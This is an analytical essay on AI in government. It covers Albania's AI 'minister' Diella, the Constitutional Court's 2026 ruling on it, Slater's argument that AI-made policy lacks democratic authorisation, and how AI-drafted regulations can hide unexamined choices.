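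By mid-August 2026, prosecutors had charged the agency's director, the deputy director and two owners of technology companies but had not indicted any of them, so the charges are not findings of guilt. Tirana Times reported that both officials had been under house arrest. On 26 August, police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure in the group, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026). The contract to develop Diella is not among the suspect tenders, so the case is not evidence that anyone tampered with the system.

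Prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. If that happened, software overseeing those tenders would have recorded that a bidder had dropped his appeals. It might have flagged the number as unusual, but a person would have had to find out why he had withdrawn them, and would have needed protection from the kidnappers.

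Outside checks on Diella are weak so far. The government has said Diella's decisions will be auditable, but two Albanian organisations, KShH and SCiDEV (2025), found that the country's guidance on AI creates no clear legal duties and provides no mechanism for oversight, liability or assessing effects on human rights. A useful audit would need people outside AKSHI and the prime minister's office who could see how the system is set up and test it, for example by rerunning old tenders with the firms' names swapped.

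### The Constitutional Court's decision

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the passages about Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or statute. On 8 October 2026, the Court rejected the request by a majority.

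Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the Constitutional Court's announcement. The Court stated as a principle that using AI cannot change the constitutional and legal order that governs public powers, responsibility and accountability, and that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace those powers. It then considered three kinds of case it has the power to hear and found that the request fitted none of them.

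| What the Court can review | Why the request failed |
|---|---|
| Whether general rules comply with the constitution | The passages concerned one person, the prime minister, and set no general rule |
| Disputes between state bodies over their powers | The members of parliament weren't a party to such a dispute or directly harmed by one |
| Whether the holder of a constitutional office was eligible and properly appointed | No such office-holder existed |

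The Court explained the last point in its full reasons, published on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the Court described Diella as an AI program with no physical form, legal capacity or rights of its own. The rules on who may be a minister therefore don't apply to it. Diella isn't a ministry either, because it has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility of its own. The Court called it a platform for processing data in public procurement.

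Oddly, this means the government can keep calling Diella a minister, since the constitution's requirements for ministers don't apply to something that isn't one. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have annulled the passages as unconstitutional, which would have ended the confusion about the title. Still, the majority's description seems correct, and it may prove useful because a firm that loses a tender can cite it against any official who claims that Diella made the decision.

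The Court didn't decide whether the president was entitled to give Rama this responsibility, and the question may never come before it again. That is because the state bodies best placed to bring a dispute over powers are the prime minister, who received the responsibility, the cabinet he leads, and a parliament in which his party has a majority. It is also unclear how much weight the statement about AI will carry, since the request failed for other reasons.

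For bidders, the biggest gap is that the Court had no actual tender to consider. Suppose an official approves all 500 rankings that Diella produces in a year without ever reading the bids. The official still formally holds the power to award contracts, but the awards would count as automated decisions under Bygrave's test, and someone could argue that the power has moved to a tool in the way the Court ruled out. Until an Albanian court hears such a case, officials won't know how closely they have to check Diella's work.

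### The argument from authorisation

The Court derived its principle from the rule of law. Joe Slater, a philosopher at the University of Glasgow, argues on moral grounds for a similar conclusion, that some decisions bind a society only if they are made by the people entitled to make them. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater, 2025) begins with the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's proposal to choose legislators by lottery. Each subject, such as farming or tax, would have its own legislature of about 300 members serving three-year terms. Rich interests would have less reason to buy influence over people with so little power for so short a time. Guerrero expects the resulting laws to be better and to follow public opinion more closely.

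Slater points out that if these two benefits were all that mattered, a good enough AI should make the laws instead. He imagines a system called Landru that surveys the whole population and proposes better policies than politicians do. Politicians start copying its proposals, and eventually voters hand policy over to it completely in a referendum.

In Slater's view, both systems lack authorisation. An assistant who orders new furniture without permission wrongs her employer, even if the employer would have ordered the same furniture. Similarly, a society that leaves its important decisions to Landru no longer governs itself, even if it likes the results. Slater relies on the philosopher Ben Colburn's account of autonomy, which requires people to make the decisions that shape their lives and bear responsibility for the consequences. Slater concludes that an autonomous society must give the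 public a regular say and let them learn what the policies are and the reasons for preferring them to the alternatives.

The argument is persuasive, but it applies equally to 300 citizens chosen by lot, so it isn't specific to machines. Slater would accept laws written by either if the public then authorised them. In Ireland, a randomly selected assembly helped frame the question for a referendum on abortion, and voters made the decision.

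Voters authorise individual government decisions only indirectly. Parliament passes a statute, the government appoints officials, and the officials apply the statute to decide matters such as Benali's visa or who should resurface a particular road. Software can also make decisions under this arrangement. In Finland, parliament has permitted automated decisions, and named officials adopt the rules that the software applies. Albania's decrees provide weaker authorisation because they made Rama responsible for Diella without specifying what Diella may decide.

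Slater considers whether voters could authorise a machine like Landru to set policy by voting every fifty years on whether to keep it, and argues that authorisation has to be more regular than a one-off or occasional vote. A vote every four years would be better, but only if voters had an alternative. After a generation without politicians, there might be no parties with programmes and few officials who knew how to write a budget. Voters would then keep Landru because nobody else could govern, and their right to choose human government would be worth little.

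Slater also argues that the public can't authorise the proposals of a "black box", a system whose inner workings nobody can follow. That seems too strict for a single proposal. Voters can't inspect a human minister's brain either, so they judge the reasons she gives. If Landru proposes doubling spending on bridge inspections and supplies the accident figures and costs, an engineer can check the argument without knowing how Landru arrived at it. The inner workings matter more when there are many proposals. If eight out of ten road specifications favoured the same firm, each might come with a plausible reason, and only someone who examined all ten would notice the pattern. So voters need independent tests of how the system behaves across many proposals, as well as explanations of each one.

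### Removing, questioning and punishing a machine

Diella is in one sense easier to remove than a human minister, because a technician could switch it off the same day Parliament voted to do so. But the next version may share its faults, whereas voters who remove a minister usually get someone with different aims. The prospect of removal also gives a minister a reason to behave well. With an AI system, that incentive falls on the developer, who may improve the software for fear of losing the contract.

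Questioning a machine could be more productive than questioning a minister. A parliamentary committee could submit the same tender a hundred times, changing only the firm's name, to see whether the name affects the result. It could not practically test a minister this way. But a machine can't commit the government. A minister who tells parliament that she will reopen a tender has made a promise, and may have to resign if she breaks it. The same answer from Diella's avatar would have no force until a person with authority over the tender adopted it.

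Punishment is the hardest to transfer to an AI. A fine deters a company because its owners lose money and can change how the company behaves. Defenders of AI office-holders could point out that companies aren't human either, but can own property, lose lawsuits and pay fines. A legislature could similarly give an AI minister a fund to compensate firms that the minister wrongly excluded. This would help the firms, but the money would come from taxpayers, and no one who controlled the system would be poorer.

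The one known lawsuit about Diella seeks to hold people and institutions responsible, since suing Diella itself would have been pointless. Anila Bisha, an actor, alleges that the government used her face and voice for the avatar without permission, which the government denies. DW reported that she named the cabinet, AKSHI, a private company and Rama as defendants and asked for €1 million in damages.

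A legislature could change these rules by dropping the citizenship requirement for ministers and giving software the legal power to award contracts. The software would then have the powers of an office, but people would still have to bear the consequences if those powers were misused. Calling the software a minister therefore doesn't benefit the public, and it may lead a losing bidder to complain to an avatar instead of to Rama.

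Making Rama responsible is clearer, but he can't examine every road contract, and he controls the system whose failures he is supposed to answer for. Bidders would be better protected if a named official were responsible for each award and another official, outside the prime minister's office, were responsible for testing Diella.

### When AI drafts the rules

AI can also influence public decisions by writing the rules that officials apply. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the United Arab Emirates would use AI to draft new laws and suggest changes to existing ones. The government expected this to make lawmaking 70 percent faster. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer had told staff that the rules didn't need to be perfect, only "good enough".

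Both plans leave the final approval to people, so neither resembles Landru. But the Emirates' federal laws come from rulers and a cabinet whom the public doesn't elect, so by Slater's standard they lacked authorisation even before anyone used AI. The American department acts under statutes passed by an elected Congress, and the danger there is that officials approve a regulation without noticing some of the choices in it.

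Suppose a transport minister wants bus operators to report serious brake faults promptly and asks an AI to draft a regulation. The AI returns forty well-organised pages.

| The minister's instruction | What the draft says | What it could have said |
|---|---|---|
| "Serious" faults | Faults that keep a bus off the road for over 24 hours | Any loss of braking with passengers on board |
| "Promptly" | Within ten working days | Within 24 hours |
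| "Bus operators" | Firms with at least ten buses | All firms |

The draft may exempt small firms only because many of the regulations in the model's training data do. Suppose the exempt firms run 15 percent of the country's buses but have 30 percent of its brake failures, because their buses are older. Exempting them then raises serious questions of safety and cost that the minister never considered. Her lawyers may not notice these questions either, since the draft is lawful and that is what they are checking.

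This problem with drafts predates AI. Ministers sign regulations they haven't read in full, and lobbyists supply legislators with ready-made bills. A careful human drafter would ask the minister's office whether to include small firms, and an AI can list such questions just as well if someone tells it to. But AI's speed makes the problem worse. A department that can produce a draft in minutes will be tempted to issue more rules without hiring more people to read them. If several departments use the same model, the same unexamined exemption could end up in dozens of regulations.

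Reviewers can find hidden choices by asking the AI for several separate drafts from the same instructions. If one draft exempts firms with fewer than ten buses, another sets the limit at twenty and a third exempts nobody, the instructions didn't settle who is exempt, and the minister has to decide. Comparing drafts won't reveal a choice that is the same in all of them, just as several epidemic models can produce similar results because they share a mistaken assumption. Someone who knows the bus industry should also compare the draft with the instructions, preferably after writing down what she expects the rule to cover.

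Testing the rule on particular cases also helps. A legislator who may not be able to judge forty pages of definitions can easily judge whether a firm with nine buses should have to report a brake failure on a school run.

The department could then publish a short list of the choices in the draft, with the reason for each and the name of the official who approved it. In the United States, the agency could publish the list with the proposed regulation when it asks for public comments. A parent whose child travels with the nine-bus firm could object to the exemption without first finding it on page 31.
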